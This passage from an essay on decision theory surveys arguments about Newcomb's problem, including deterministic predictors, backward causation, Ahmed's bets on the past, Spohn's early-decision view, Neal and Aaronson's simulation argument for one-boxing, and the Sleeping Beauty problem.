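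Pollock defends two-boxing by saying that if the two variants are equally common, a rational and informed chooser will get $501,000 on average, so the taunt that two-boxers don't get rich doesn't apply to her. But a two-boxer who expects that much doesn't believe the predictor is accurate about people like her, so she isn't facing Newcomb's problem. Pollock partly recognises this. He says that if the predictor's cue can be used to predict the result of even careful reasoning, then the cue determines the choice and the chooser has no real choice to make. Neal finds this strange, because if a gene or an upbringing made choices involuntary, it would do so whether or not a predictor used it.

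There is much less room for dispute on the causal question. The predictor's output depends on the chooser's traits, what other people did in the trials and a random number, all of which are fixed before she starts to think. If somebody grabbed her hand at the last moment and made her take the other option, the contents of the opaque box would be the same. The forecast doesn't affect her either, as long as she doesn't learn it. It matches her choice more often than chance because her traits, or things correlated with them such as her schooling and her relatives, also helped shape how she decides. Ahmed could accept all of this and still take one box.

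## A deterministic player measured in advance

Neal's statistician is only moderately accurate, knowing just a few of the chooser's traits. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a predictor that could measure every particle in the chooser's body might do much better. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, described such a predictor to answer philosophers who had called Newcomb's problem physically impossible. He also argued that the player in his story influences what the predictor did the day before.

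### The dwarfs' cheque

On her birthday the player finds two open boxes on her kitchen table. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty, but a note says it holds a cheque too small to see, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. The second box is hers whatever she does. She has one minute to decide whether to take the £1,000 as well, and if she leaves it, it will burn. The note's writers say they have already forecast her decision and made the tiny cheque out for £1,000,000 only if they expected her to leave the £1,000. She assumes her sister is playing a joke and takes everything, and the bank gives her nothing for the tiny cheque.

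Over the following months, thousands of people report the same game, and the forecasts are always right. The writers, who call themselves the dwarfs, eventually explain their method. They consist of particles far smaller than any in a human body, so they can measure human particles very accurately. Their computer has recorded the motion of human particles for decades and calculates where they will go next. The results are accurate enough to forecast every chemical and nuclear reaction in a person, and so what the person will do, up to 24 hours ahead. After that the errors are too large.

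The dwarfs can also push human-sized matter about, but so feebly that a push takes more than 24 hours to grow into anything a person could notice. This gives the game a strict timetable:

- 24 hours before the deadline, the dwarfs forecast the choice and write the tiny cheque. If they expect the player to leave the £1,000, they begin the pushes that will burn it.
- One minute before the deadline, the player finishes reading the note.
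- One minute after the deadline, the £1,000 cheque catches fire if she left it.

The same delay keeps the forecast secret. Even if the dwarfs started sending a message as soon as they knew the answer, it would reach the kitchen table at least a minute too late. No human instrument can detect the tiny cheque either. For one day, then, the forecast can't reach anyone who might react to it, which puts the dwarfs almost in the position of Rummens and Cuypers's external predictor.

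Schmidt had shown that in Newtonian mechanics with point particles, a predictor with accurate enough local measurements can forecast any event, but he didn't prove that creatures like the dwarfs are possible. He didn't show that they could calculate fast enough, though he suggested that they might look up the answer in a book of earlier calculations. He also didn't show that their pushes could be too weak to upset a forecast within a day and still strong enough to burn a cheque soon afterwards. He conceded that physicists usually interpret quantum mechanics as indeterministic, though the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation is deterministic. But the story seems coherent, which is all he needs to ask what causes what in it.

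### Whether the player causes the million

Schmidt accepts that no matter, energy or signal goes back in time. He asks how people who lived with the dwarfs would talk about causes. His model is a story by the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a tribe sends its young men on a six-day lion hunt. They travel for two days, hunt for two and return for two. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunting is over. If the men have always been brave when he danced to the end, and never otherwise, he may well feel that their past bravery is partly up to him.

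Schmidt describes his own case in two ways. In the "mechanical" description, an arrangement of particles led both to the forecast and, a day later, to the choice. In the "anthropic" one, the player thought it over and decided to take the money, and as a result the dwarfs forecast that she would. He thinks most people would come to prefer the second. He illustrates this with a variant in which robots replace the friendly dwarfs and kill a dwarf whenever they forecast that the player will take the £1,000. A greedy player knows this and takes the money anyway. Schmidt expects a court to find that she caused the killing, even though it happened the day before her choice.

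The court might well convict, but it could do so without believing in backward causation. The player has shown that a dwarf's life matters less to them than £1,000. Punishment would also deter others through ordinary causation, since people who had heard about the sentence would already be inclined to leave the money when the robots measured them.

Schmidt's better argument answers the objection that earlier particles caused both the choice and the cheque, so neither caused the other. He replies that in a deterministic universe the whole earlier state of the world is a common cause of any two later events, so the objection would rule out all causation. He is right that a shared cause isn't enough to rule out a causal link. But interventionist accounts of causation, such as Judea Pearl's, supply a sharper test, which is whether one event would change if something from outside set the other,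 cutting it off from its usual causes. Striking a match this way produces a flame, but making the player take the £1,000 this way, after the dwarfs have written their cheque, doesn't change the cheque. The choice therefore fails the test that the match passes, although each pair of events has a common cause.

In Schmidt's world, however, nobody could carry out this experiment. If the player tossed a coin, or a friend grabbed her wrist, the dwarfs would have foreseen that too, and the cheque would still match what she did. Peter Menzies and Huw Price have defended an agency theory of causation, on which, roughly, one event causes another if the correlation between them holds even when a free agent directly controls the first. By that standard, the choice causes the cheque.

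The interventionist has the better of this, I think the players themselves should agree, because they know how the dwarfs work.

The dwarfs fit the cheque to the choice in advance, so any test of the choice's effect on the cheque reveals little. Doctors would likewise learn little from a drug trial if they gave the drug only to patients who were going to recover anyway.

Neal likewise finds no backward causation here in the ordinary sense. He also objects to the time limit, because he requires that the chooser have ample time to think. He says that if Schmidt's argument needs a one-minute limit, the paper undermines it, since the paper clearly took longer than that to write. But he suspects that Schmidt could have allowed more time, and the timetable does leave room for it. The dwarfs could deliver the note 23 hours before the deadline and still have written the cheque an hour earlier. The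 year between birthdays is a bigger complication. By her second game the player has had months to decide, and any decision she made before the dwarfs measured her could influence the forecast in the ordinary way.

Schmidt shows that his kind of backward causation can't produce the paradoxes people usually fear from it, such as a person preventing their own birth. The supposed influence of a choice on the dwarfs reaches back at most 24 hours, and the dwarfs' influence on human affairs takes at least 24 hours and one minute to arrive. Any chain of influence that goes back and returns therefore ends at least a minute after it began.

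William Lane Craig defends one-boxing without backward causation. In *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), he argues that God's past knowledge depends counterfactually on what people will do. Had the chooser taken both boxes, God would have known it and left the opaque box empty. Padgett, in *Divine Foreknowledge and the Arrow of Time*, agrees that nobody can cause the past, but thinks there are other ways that might reconcile foreknowledge with freedom. In *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, Todd contends that infallible foreknowledge would require causes that already determine the act, and that these causes would be the real threat to freedom. The dwarfs rely on such causes, so Craig's claim about what would have been different needs testing in a deterministic world.

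### Small miracles and a changed past

If the player in a deterministic world had done something else, either the past would have been different or one of the actual laws would have failed. This is awkward for CDT. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, the player controls neither the past nor the laws, so it seems that she should hold both fixed when she compares her options, but then only one option is possible.

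In working out what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, David Lewis kept the past fixed and allowed a small violation of the laws of nature. Suppose that the player left the £1,000. In the most similar world where she takes it, history is the same until just before the choice. Then a neuron fires that did not actually fire, a violation of our laws that Lewis called a small miracle, and everything afterwards follows the laws. The miracle happens long after the dwarfs wrote the cheque, so on his account, if she had taken the £1,000, she would have had the million as well.

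Lewis knew that people sometimes reason in the other direction. McNamara gives an example in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Fred is standing on a roof with no net below. One friend says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred is sensible and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. The second friend is using a backtracking counterfactual, which supposes a different past to fit the act. Lewis held that only counterfactuals like the first friend's describe an act's effects.

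On Cian Dorr's view, if the player had acted otherwise, the laws would have been the same, but microscopic history would have been slightly different all the way back, while visible history would have been almost the same. He makes Lewis's miracles look strange with the example of Frank, who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water during a debate, the law would have been false and his whole career a mistake.

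Dorr's approach probably reverses the verdict about the dwarfs. If the player's particles had been different the day before, the dwarfs would have measured the difference and written a different cheque. It is then true that she would have lost the million, and this doesn't require anything to travel back in time.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also reject Lewis's miracles for Newcomb's problem, using a dilemma from Terence Horgan. If the miracle doesn't change the forecast, the predictor is wrong, which contradicts its record. If the miracle does change the forecast, the box is empty. A two-boxer can accept the first alternative, because a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time may be wrong in a situation that never arises, and even the dwarfs promised only to calculate what would happen under the actual laws.

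### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed turned this dispute into an objection to CDT that needs no predictor. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain that determinism is true and must accept one of two bets by raising or lowering her hand. Both bets are on a proposition P about the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC. P is true if that state, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

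| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (Bet 1) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand (Bet 2) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Nothing she does now can affect 10 million BC. Let p be her probability that P is true. CDT then gives

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her hand is $9 better whatever p is. But if she raises it, the past must have determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this beforehand. The table also includes a $10 win and a $10 loss, but neither can happen under the actual laws. CDT counts them because it compares what would happen if she acted otherwise, and on Lewis's account that includes worlds with a small miracle. Ahmed concludes that raising her hand amounts to betting against the laws of nature.

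Ahmed's case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the ancient past in place of the forecast. He thinks his case is more damaging for two reasons. Many thoughtful people take both boxes, but everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred the bet that wins $1. Also, plenty of sensible people believe in determinism, while few believe in unerring predictors.

The problem would remain without strict determinism. Suppose the laws make it only 80 per cent likely that some past condition matches the hand Suzie will lower or raise, and that the prizes are $3 and $1, with losses of the same sizes.

 

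In this version, raising her hand wins $3 if the condition Q held and loses $1 if it didn't, while lowering it wins $1 if Q held and loses $3 if it didn't. If Q is 20 per cent likely given that she raises her hand and 80 per cent likely given that she lowers it, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average and people who lower them gain 20 cents. CDT still favours raising, because the result is $2 better whether or not Q held.

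An agency theorist could answer that Suzie's act causes the ancient state, in which case, according to CDT, she should lower her hand. Ahmed replies that every act would then influence all the past events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this result is about causation at all. The reply also counts against Schmidt. Suzie can lower her hand so that P will have been true, just as Schmidt's player leaves the £1,000 so that the dwarfs will have written a million. If acting for the sake of a past event is a sign of causing it, she causes something that happened millions of years before there were people.

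### How causal theorists reply

Some causal theorists accept the advice to raise the hand. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, treats P as, in effect, a forecast that Suzie will lower her hand. It would be good news if P were true, but she can't affect whether it is, so she may as well take the better bet.

Schwarz thinks the usual wording makes this look worse than it is. If the bet is that the past causes Suzie to lower her hand, she can make that false by raising it, and CDT then agrees with Ahmed. The same happens if the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her hand, because the payment then depends on what she does now. In a proper test of CDT, P must be a long list of possible states of the ancient world, and someone must check whether one of them obtained. Schwarz finds raising the hand more attractive when the bet is set up this way. Ahmed's pub survey is weaker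 evidence if the people he asked had one of the other versions in mind.

A companion case is harder to explain away, and Schwarz regards it as the real challenge. Suzie is almost certain that L, a set of deterministic laws, is true, and she wants to say something true. She can affirm L or deny it. Surely she should affirm it. Suppose that L is true and she affirms it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, there would have been a small miracle, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Denying L would be right whenever affirming it would be, so CDT can't recommend affirming it. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that no theory in a broad class that includes the standard forms of CDT can recommend both taking two boxes in every Newcomb problem and affirming deterministic laws that the chooser has good reason to believe.

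Dorr's changed past gives Ahmed's preferred answer in both cases. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, shows that the problem returns if the bet is reworded. The new bet is on the proposition that the laws, whatever they might have been, together with the state the world actually had at noon yesterday, determine that Suzie lowers her hand. Dorr holds the laws fixed, and the proposition is about the actual past, so its truth no longer varies with what she does. CDT again recommends the bet that is sure to lose.

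Others have tried to avoid choosing whether the past or the laws would have been different. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes a reading on which both would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, offers two ways to deal with the case about affirming L, one of which allows impossible worlds into the comparison. McNamara argues that what people hold fixed depends on which question matters in the context. Suzie's case raises two questions, whether P is true and whether the laws hold. Holding fixed the answer to the first favours raising her hand, while holding fixed the answer to the second favours lowering it. McNamara adjusts CDT to handle such conflicts, so that it recommends the winning bet.

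In earlier work Sandgren and Williamson suggested ignoring any outcome that Suzie is certain would break the laws. The remaining outcomes are a loss of $1 for raising her hand and a gain of $1 for lowering it. Kment answers with a bet that also depends on a coin tossed yesterday, with a 40 per cent chance of heads. Raising her hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each act can now win or lose without breaking a law, so there is nothing to ignore, and the theory recommends raising. Yet hand-raisers win only 40 per cent of the time, and hand-lowerers 60 per cent. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, worries instead that the proposal may not always recommend taking both boxes, which was the original point of CDT.

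James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, argues that if the past and the laws leave Suzie only one option, she isn't really choosing. She should therefore deliberate as though determinism were false. Kment tests this by imagining a bet on determinism offered to someone who is nearly certain that it is true. Betting on it wins $1 million if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1 million if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, this person should deliberate as though determinism were false, and so bet against it to win $1.

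Kment's own theory combines EDT and CDT. A chooser evaluates her options by EDT on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine her act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't, then weights the two results by how likely she thinks each assumption is. Suppose that an oracle is right 99 per cent of the time and that she thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is certain that nothing determines her act, one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. If she is certain that something does, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. The values jump when she goes from the first belief to the second, even if she already thought that the past made her act 99.99 per cent likely. Kment defends the jump by arguing that she should assess each act on the assumption that it is possible, and that this assumption tells her a great deal about the past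 only if determinism is true. The theory solves Suzie's problem, but it seems a serious drawback that a convinced determinist would have to take one box even from Neal's statistician, whose method has nothing to do with determinism.

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies to Elga by treating the laws as predictors. A chooser's opinion about the past can shift as she comes to expect one act or another, and Fusco uses this to resist an assumption in Elga's proof about how CDT must evaluate the two cases. Causal theorists have not agreed on any of these repairs. They may not need one for the original bet, since a two-boxer who would ignore yesterday's forecast has no obvious reason to defer to the state of the world in 10 million BC. But CDT does need some revision to handle the choice of whether to affirm a law that one believes.

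### Whether the decision comes before the forecast

Another way to defend one-boxing is to place the decision before the forecast. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) gave up two-boxing after defending it for decades, but he still considers himself a causal decision theorist. He distinguishes the decision, a state of mind, from the act of picking up the boxes. If the decision exists before the forecast, it can cause both the forecast and the act without backward causation.

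Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether they drink. By noon they will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how anyone who knows this could form the intention. Spohn's answer is to decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so its total effects are $10,000 and a few hours of illness, which is a good bargain.

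Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. A decision to take one box leads the predictor to put the million in the opaque box and later leads the chooser to leave the $1,000. A diagram that omits the decision seems to need an arrow running backwards from the act to the forecast. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow", left over from the common cause, which is the decision. He doesn't extend this treatment to every correlation. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, he would smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire.

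Someone may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. Spohn suggests that such a person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this by thinking. People similarly have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that such a commitment sounds strange and calls it the weak part of his account.

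Viger and colleagues try to repair it by treating a decision as a process that starts before the forecast and ends with the act. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, yet instructors insist on it, because a golfer can't reliably hit the ball well without swinging in a way that leads to a good follow-through. A golfer with a sore shoulder who decided she could safely stop once the ball was in the air would hit one bad shot after another. Similarly, they argue, a rational person's beliefs and intentions are consistent over time, so someone who is going to take the $1,000 at the end will already have seemed like a two-boxer to the predictor. They accept that a friend who replaced the player at the last minute, without being interviewed, should take both boxes.

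Neal replies that thinking about a problem includes being able to reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Viger and colleagues say that when a player is going to change their mind, the signs are already present at the interview and the predictor can read them. But this explains only how the forecast could be accurate. A tendency to find the two-boxers' argument convincing may show up in an interview and later help cause the choice, without being the first stage of a decision about boxes that the person hasn't yet heard of.

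Schmidt's player on her first birthday is in this position. The dwarfs forecast her choice a day before she knew there was a game. Viger and colleagues consider forecasts made in the remote past and say that only the last part of the causal chain then corresponds to anything in the player's mind. If so, the part before the forecast wasn't her decision. Spohn's advice works for someone who hears about the game beforehand and can bind herself to one box, and most two-boxers would give her the same advice. A player who starts thinking only after the dwarfs have written the cheque has no earlier decision to make.

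## A predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts

Schmidt's dwarfs forecast a choice by calculating how the particles in the player's body will move over the next 24 hours. The calculation covers the minute in which she makes up her mind, so something in it must correspond to each of her thoughts, including the thought that the dwarfs have already written the cheque. If a detailed enough calculation of a thinking person is itself a thinking person, then a person in the dwarfs' computer made the choice before the player did, and that choice determined what the dwarfs wrote.

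A player who knows this can't be sure she isn't the person in the computer, which gives even a follower of CDT a reason to take one box. Neal wrote a paper about this in the mid-1980s, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Neal (2006) published the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. By then the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had reached it independently in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*.

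Philosophers had discussed simulation long before that. In 1979 David Lewis called it the predictive process par excellence, and imagined a predictor copying him atom by atom to see whether the copy took the thousand. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others wrote this without noticing that the copy wouldn't know it was a copy.

### What the simulated choice causes

The argument has four premises. A predictor that is almost never wrong about people must simulate each chooser in detail. Such a simulation is conscious, with thoughts like the chooser's own. The chooser therefore can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. The simulated chooser's act causes the forecast, because the predictor sees what she does and then fills the real box.

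The causal premise is the least controversial. The simulated act comes before the forecast, so nothing has to travel back in time, and the original's act still has no effect on what is in the box. The chooser cannot find out whether she is the original or the simulation by pinching herself, because the simulated chooser feels the same pinch. This assumes that the predictor simulates the room as well as the person, and that the box stays closed. A simulated chooser who looked inside would have to see some contents before there was a forecast.

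Philosophers call this kind of ignorance self-locating uncertainty. The chooser may know everything about the set-up except which of the two beings in it she is. Neal admits that this arguably breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem, since the chooser is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes. He thinks anyone who insists on that rule should conclude that the problem can't exist with a near-perfect predictor.

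Suppose that she wants the original to be rich, whichever of the two she is. The original's winnings are then:

| | She is the original, and the simulation took one box | She is the original, and the simulation took both | She is the simulation, and the original will take one box | She is the simulation, and the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
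| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If she is the original, taking both boxes is $1,000 better. If she is the simulation, taking one is $1,000,000 better. Neither act dominates, so a follower of CDT has to weigh the two possibilities. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation. Then:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

At even odds, this is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500 in favour of one box. The two acts are equally good when s = 1/1001, so CDT recommends one box to anyone whose credence in being simulated is above about 0.1 per cent. With other prizes, the threshold is the smaller prize divided by the sum of the two.

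Because the threshold is so low, a chooser can seriously doubt the premises and still take one box. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the predictor uses simulations, a 10 per cent chance that simulations are conscious, and an even chance that she is the simulated one if both are true. Her credence in being simulated is then 0.0025, and one-boxing is worth about $1,500 more to her than two-boxing.

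EDT also favours taking one box, by $999,000 × R, which is about twice CDT's figure when the predictor is accurate. Neal explains that CDT counts only the effect of this one being's choice, while EDT also counts that choice as favourable evidence about what the other is likely to do. If both beings take one box, the original gains $999,000 in all, or twice $499,500.

Nozick's argument from the friend who can see into the opaque box also no longer supports taking both boxes. If the chooser is the simulation, the friend may not exist. Neal thinks that a friend who does exist and understands the situation will advise taking one box.

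### Whether accurate forecasts need a simulation

Neal's statistician could improve its forecasts up to a point by asking more questions. Once the data include the strengths of individual synapses, nobody in the records resembles the chooser closely enough to serve as a guide. The predictor then has to know how brains work and calculate what the chooser's brain will do in this room. The decision might depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or the chooser's pencil breaks in the middle of a sum.

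In Aaronson's example, the predictor's pomposity reminds a chooser of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once told him off for hiding candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. To foresee this, a predictor has to know about the camp, the counsellor and the candy. Aaronson calls predicting the choice "you-complete", by analogy with the complete problems of computer science, where a method for solving one would also solve every other problem in its class. Whoever can reliably forecast how many boxes someone will take can forecast everything else about that person.

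A reader, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor needs only one fact about the chooser, and that this fact might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the chooser could make it depend on any memory or feeling he liked. Another reader doubted that people can do that, given their limited powers of thought. Aaronson then settled for the weaker claim that the predictor has to reproduce whatever might affect the choice, at least at the moment of choosing.

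A predictor might need to simulate very little of many people's thinking. Wolfgang pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether someone knew it and accepted it. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for decades is also easy to forecast, though the forecast would have been wrong for Spohn, who switched to one-boxing. So a predictor that turned away everyone who was undecided might have a nearly perfect record with a short questionnaire. But people with such settled views could usually guess what the predictor had forecast, and then the problem would fail Neal's condition on private knowledge. The premise that the predictor must simulate the chooser is much more plausible when she has no idea what she will do or what the predictor expects. Neal's 2006 paper leaves it to doubters to suggest how anyone could forecast her choice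 almost perfectly without either simulation or backward causation.

One of Aaronson's anonymous readers suggested that the predictor cheats. If a predictor has never been wrong, the simplest explanation may be that it changes the contents of the boxes after people choose. Someone who met such a predictor would find this hard to rule out, and the possibility is another reason to take one box.

### Whether the simulation has a mind

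Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether something has a mind depends on how its internal states affect one another and its behaviour, not on what it is made of. Aaronson reaches a similar position in his post by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a good enough predictor contains another you. He compares this with arithmetic, where a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he adds that there seems to be no test that could distinguish a perfect predictor of someone's actions from a second copy of that person.

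Many philosophers reject functionalism. The best-known objection is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for shuffling symbols to produce sensible answers in Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. Neal gives the usual reply that the man and the room together form a system that does understand Chinese. He adds that no human could run such a program by hand, so intuitions about the man are unreliable.

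Suppose Searle is right and the simulation is a "zombie", which behaves exactly like the chooser but has no experiences. The chooser has experiences, so she knows that she is the original. Neal thinks she should then treat the predictor like one that sorts people into categories, and take both boxes. But the zombie goes through the same steps, concludes "I am conscious, so I am the original", and outputs "both boxes", so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. She can foresee this and still take both boxes if she follows CDT, as two-boxers do with any accurate predictor.

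Functionalists, for their part, must decide how to count minds. Neal asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, is running one conscious being or two. With the usual prizes the answer hardly affects the decision, because the chooser's credence in being simulated is a half in the first case and two thirds in the second, and both are hundreds of times the threshold.

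### What quantum mechanics forbids

In classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure the position and velocity of every molecule in the chooser's body to any precision without disturbing her. Quantum mechanics rules this out. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can take a system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state.

The proof takes only a few lines. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers. A copying machine would have to turn it into

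(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

The result contains squares and products of α and β. But quantum states evolve linearly, so α and β can only appear multiplied by constants and added together. Therefore, no machine can make the copy for every α and β.

This matters for predicting people only if their choices are sensitive to details that nobody can copy. Aaronson regards that as an open scientific question, because known physics and biology are consistent with either answer. He thinks the brain stores and processes information classically, but he doesn't rule out that it amplifies microscopic quantum events until they affect whether a neuron fires.

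Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't stop the predictor, because it only needs to know the probabilities. If a chooser takes one box with probability p, the predictor can put in the million with the same probability, and the chooser's expected winnings are

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

This is largest when p = 1, so tossing a coin gains nothing. The real obstacle would be not knowing the quantum state, because the predictor might then be unable to work out even the probabilities.

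Neal suspects that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being very like the chooser, but that for some people this being would fairly often make a different choice. Such mismatches would lower the predictor's accuracy, R, but they would weaken the argument for one-boxing much less, because R doesn't appear in CDT's calculation above. A rough copy that believes it is the original still decides whether the original gets the million, and the chooser might be that copy.

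A simulation can also be accurate when the forecast is not. Neal imagines a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after the simulation has finished. If the assistant makes a mistake three times in ten, R is 0.7. A simulated chooser who takes one box then raises the chance of the million from 0.3 to 0.7, adding $400,000 to the expected payoff. At even odds of being the simulation, CDT favours one box by $199,500. A statistician with the same record gives a follower of CDT no reason to take one box, so for CDT the method of prediction matters much more than its accuracy.

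A program on an ordinary digital computer is easy to copy exactly, whatever the quantum details of the hardware. If the program has no contact with the outside world, a predictor could forecast its choice perfectly by running the copy on a faster machine. Neal calls this an interesting problem but not the standard one, which is about people. He doesn't assume that the right choice for a program is also right for a human.

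### Caring about someone else's million

The payoffs in the table hold only if a simulated chooser wants the original to be rich. But a simulated chooser will never spend the money, and the predictor will probably switch the simulation off soon after the choice. If a chooser wouldn't care about the original's winnings if she were simulated, her choice matters to her only if she is the original, so she should decide as though she is. CDT then again recommends taking both boxes.

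Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated chooser has almost the same thoughts as the original and is never certain that she isn't the original. He also doubts that it is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her exact present self, and not about people who closely resemble it, would have no reason to care about her own future. Aaronson assumes as part of the set-up that anyone facing the boxes wants the person in the real world to win as much as possible, and he describes the two copies as "tethered together" by common interests.

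Neal's comparison with future selves isn't quite right. A woman's future self will remember her present and carry out her plans, but the original in the deliberation room remembers nothing that happened in the simulation. The original and the simulated woman are more like twins who separated in the examination room. A selfish person could coherently care about her own future and not about her twin's.

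The argument doesn't require much sympathy for the original, though. Suppose a simulated chooser values a dollar for the original at c times a dollar for herself. If she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, CDT favours one box whenever c × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so she needs to care only slightly more than a thousandth as much about the original's money as about her own. Neal's 2006 paper also has a version that doesn't depend on sympathy for the original. In it, the chooser always meant to give the money to a good cause, so she wants the cause to have it whether she is the original or the simulation.

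### Three simulations and a majority vote

A predictor that can't measure a brain exactly might fill in the missing details at random, run several simulations and go by what most of them do. Neal works out the case of three. Suppose that the original and all three simulated choosers take one box with the same probability p, each drawing independently, perhaps with dice. At least two of the three simulated choosers take one box with probability

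q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the original's expected winnings are

u = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000, and the solution that maximises u is p ≈ 0.99983. Expected winnings are then about $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than the original would get if everyone always took one box.

Randomising gains eight cents because a single vote for taking both boxes doesn't change the majority. If the original chooser and each simulation take both boxes about once in 6,000 tries, the original gains an average of about 17 cents from the extra $1,000. Two simulations will both do this only about once in 12 million tries, so the risk of losing the million costs about 8 cents on average. With a single simulation, every vote for both boxes would cost the million, and randomising would be a mistake. The gain is larger when the prizes are closer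 in size. If the opaque box might hold only $10,000, the best probability of taking that box alone is about 0.983, and the gain is $8.43.

A chooser can reach the same p from the inside, without knowing which of the four beings she is. There is a 1/4 chance that she is the original, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. There is a 3/4 chance that she is a simulation, in which case her vote matters only if the other two disagree, and this has probability 2p(1 − p). So:

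U(one box) − U(both boxes) = −(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This is zero at the same p. If she leaned further towards either choice, she would want to lean back. Neal takes this to refute the idea that the original and the simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. Such a person could get only $1,000,000 or $1,000, and the extra eight cents come from cases in which the copies choose differently. But the copies still share a value of p, so the result doesn't count against theories on which one chooses a policy, or the output of a program, for all of one's copies at once.

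The inside calculation has another solution, which Neal doesn't discuss. Suppose that she is sure that all four will take both boxes. Then p = 0, no single vote can change the majority, and one-boxing has an expected cost of $250 and no benefit. A follower of CDT who starts with this expectation has no reason to give it up, and the original goes home with $1,000. (Nozick's original rules would also spoil the plan of randomising, since his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who it expects will decide at random.)

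### Sleeping Beauty and the 75 per cent predictor

It is harder to work out how likely a chooser is to be in a simulation if the predictor only sometimes runs one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor decides at random whether to put in the million. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the chooser and puts in the million only if the simulated chooser one-boxes. The predictor therefore puts in the million for 75 per cent of one-boxers and 25 per cent of two-boxers.

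Philosophers know this question from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin has landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How likely should she then think it is that the coin landed heads?

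David Lewis answered 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty already knew that she would wake at least once. Elga answered 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated this many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Neal finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive. In one of them, Beauty can bet each time she wakes, winning $2 if the coin landed tails and losing $3 if it landed heads. If she thinks heads has probability 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents on each bet and refuses. But if she always accepted, she would lose $3 after heads and win $4 after tails, for an average profit of 50 cents.

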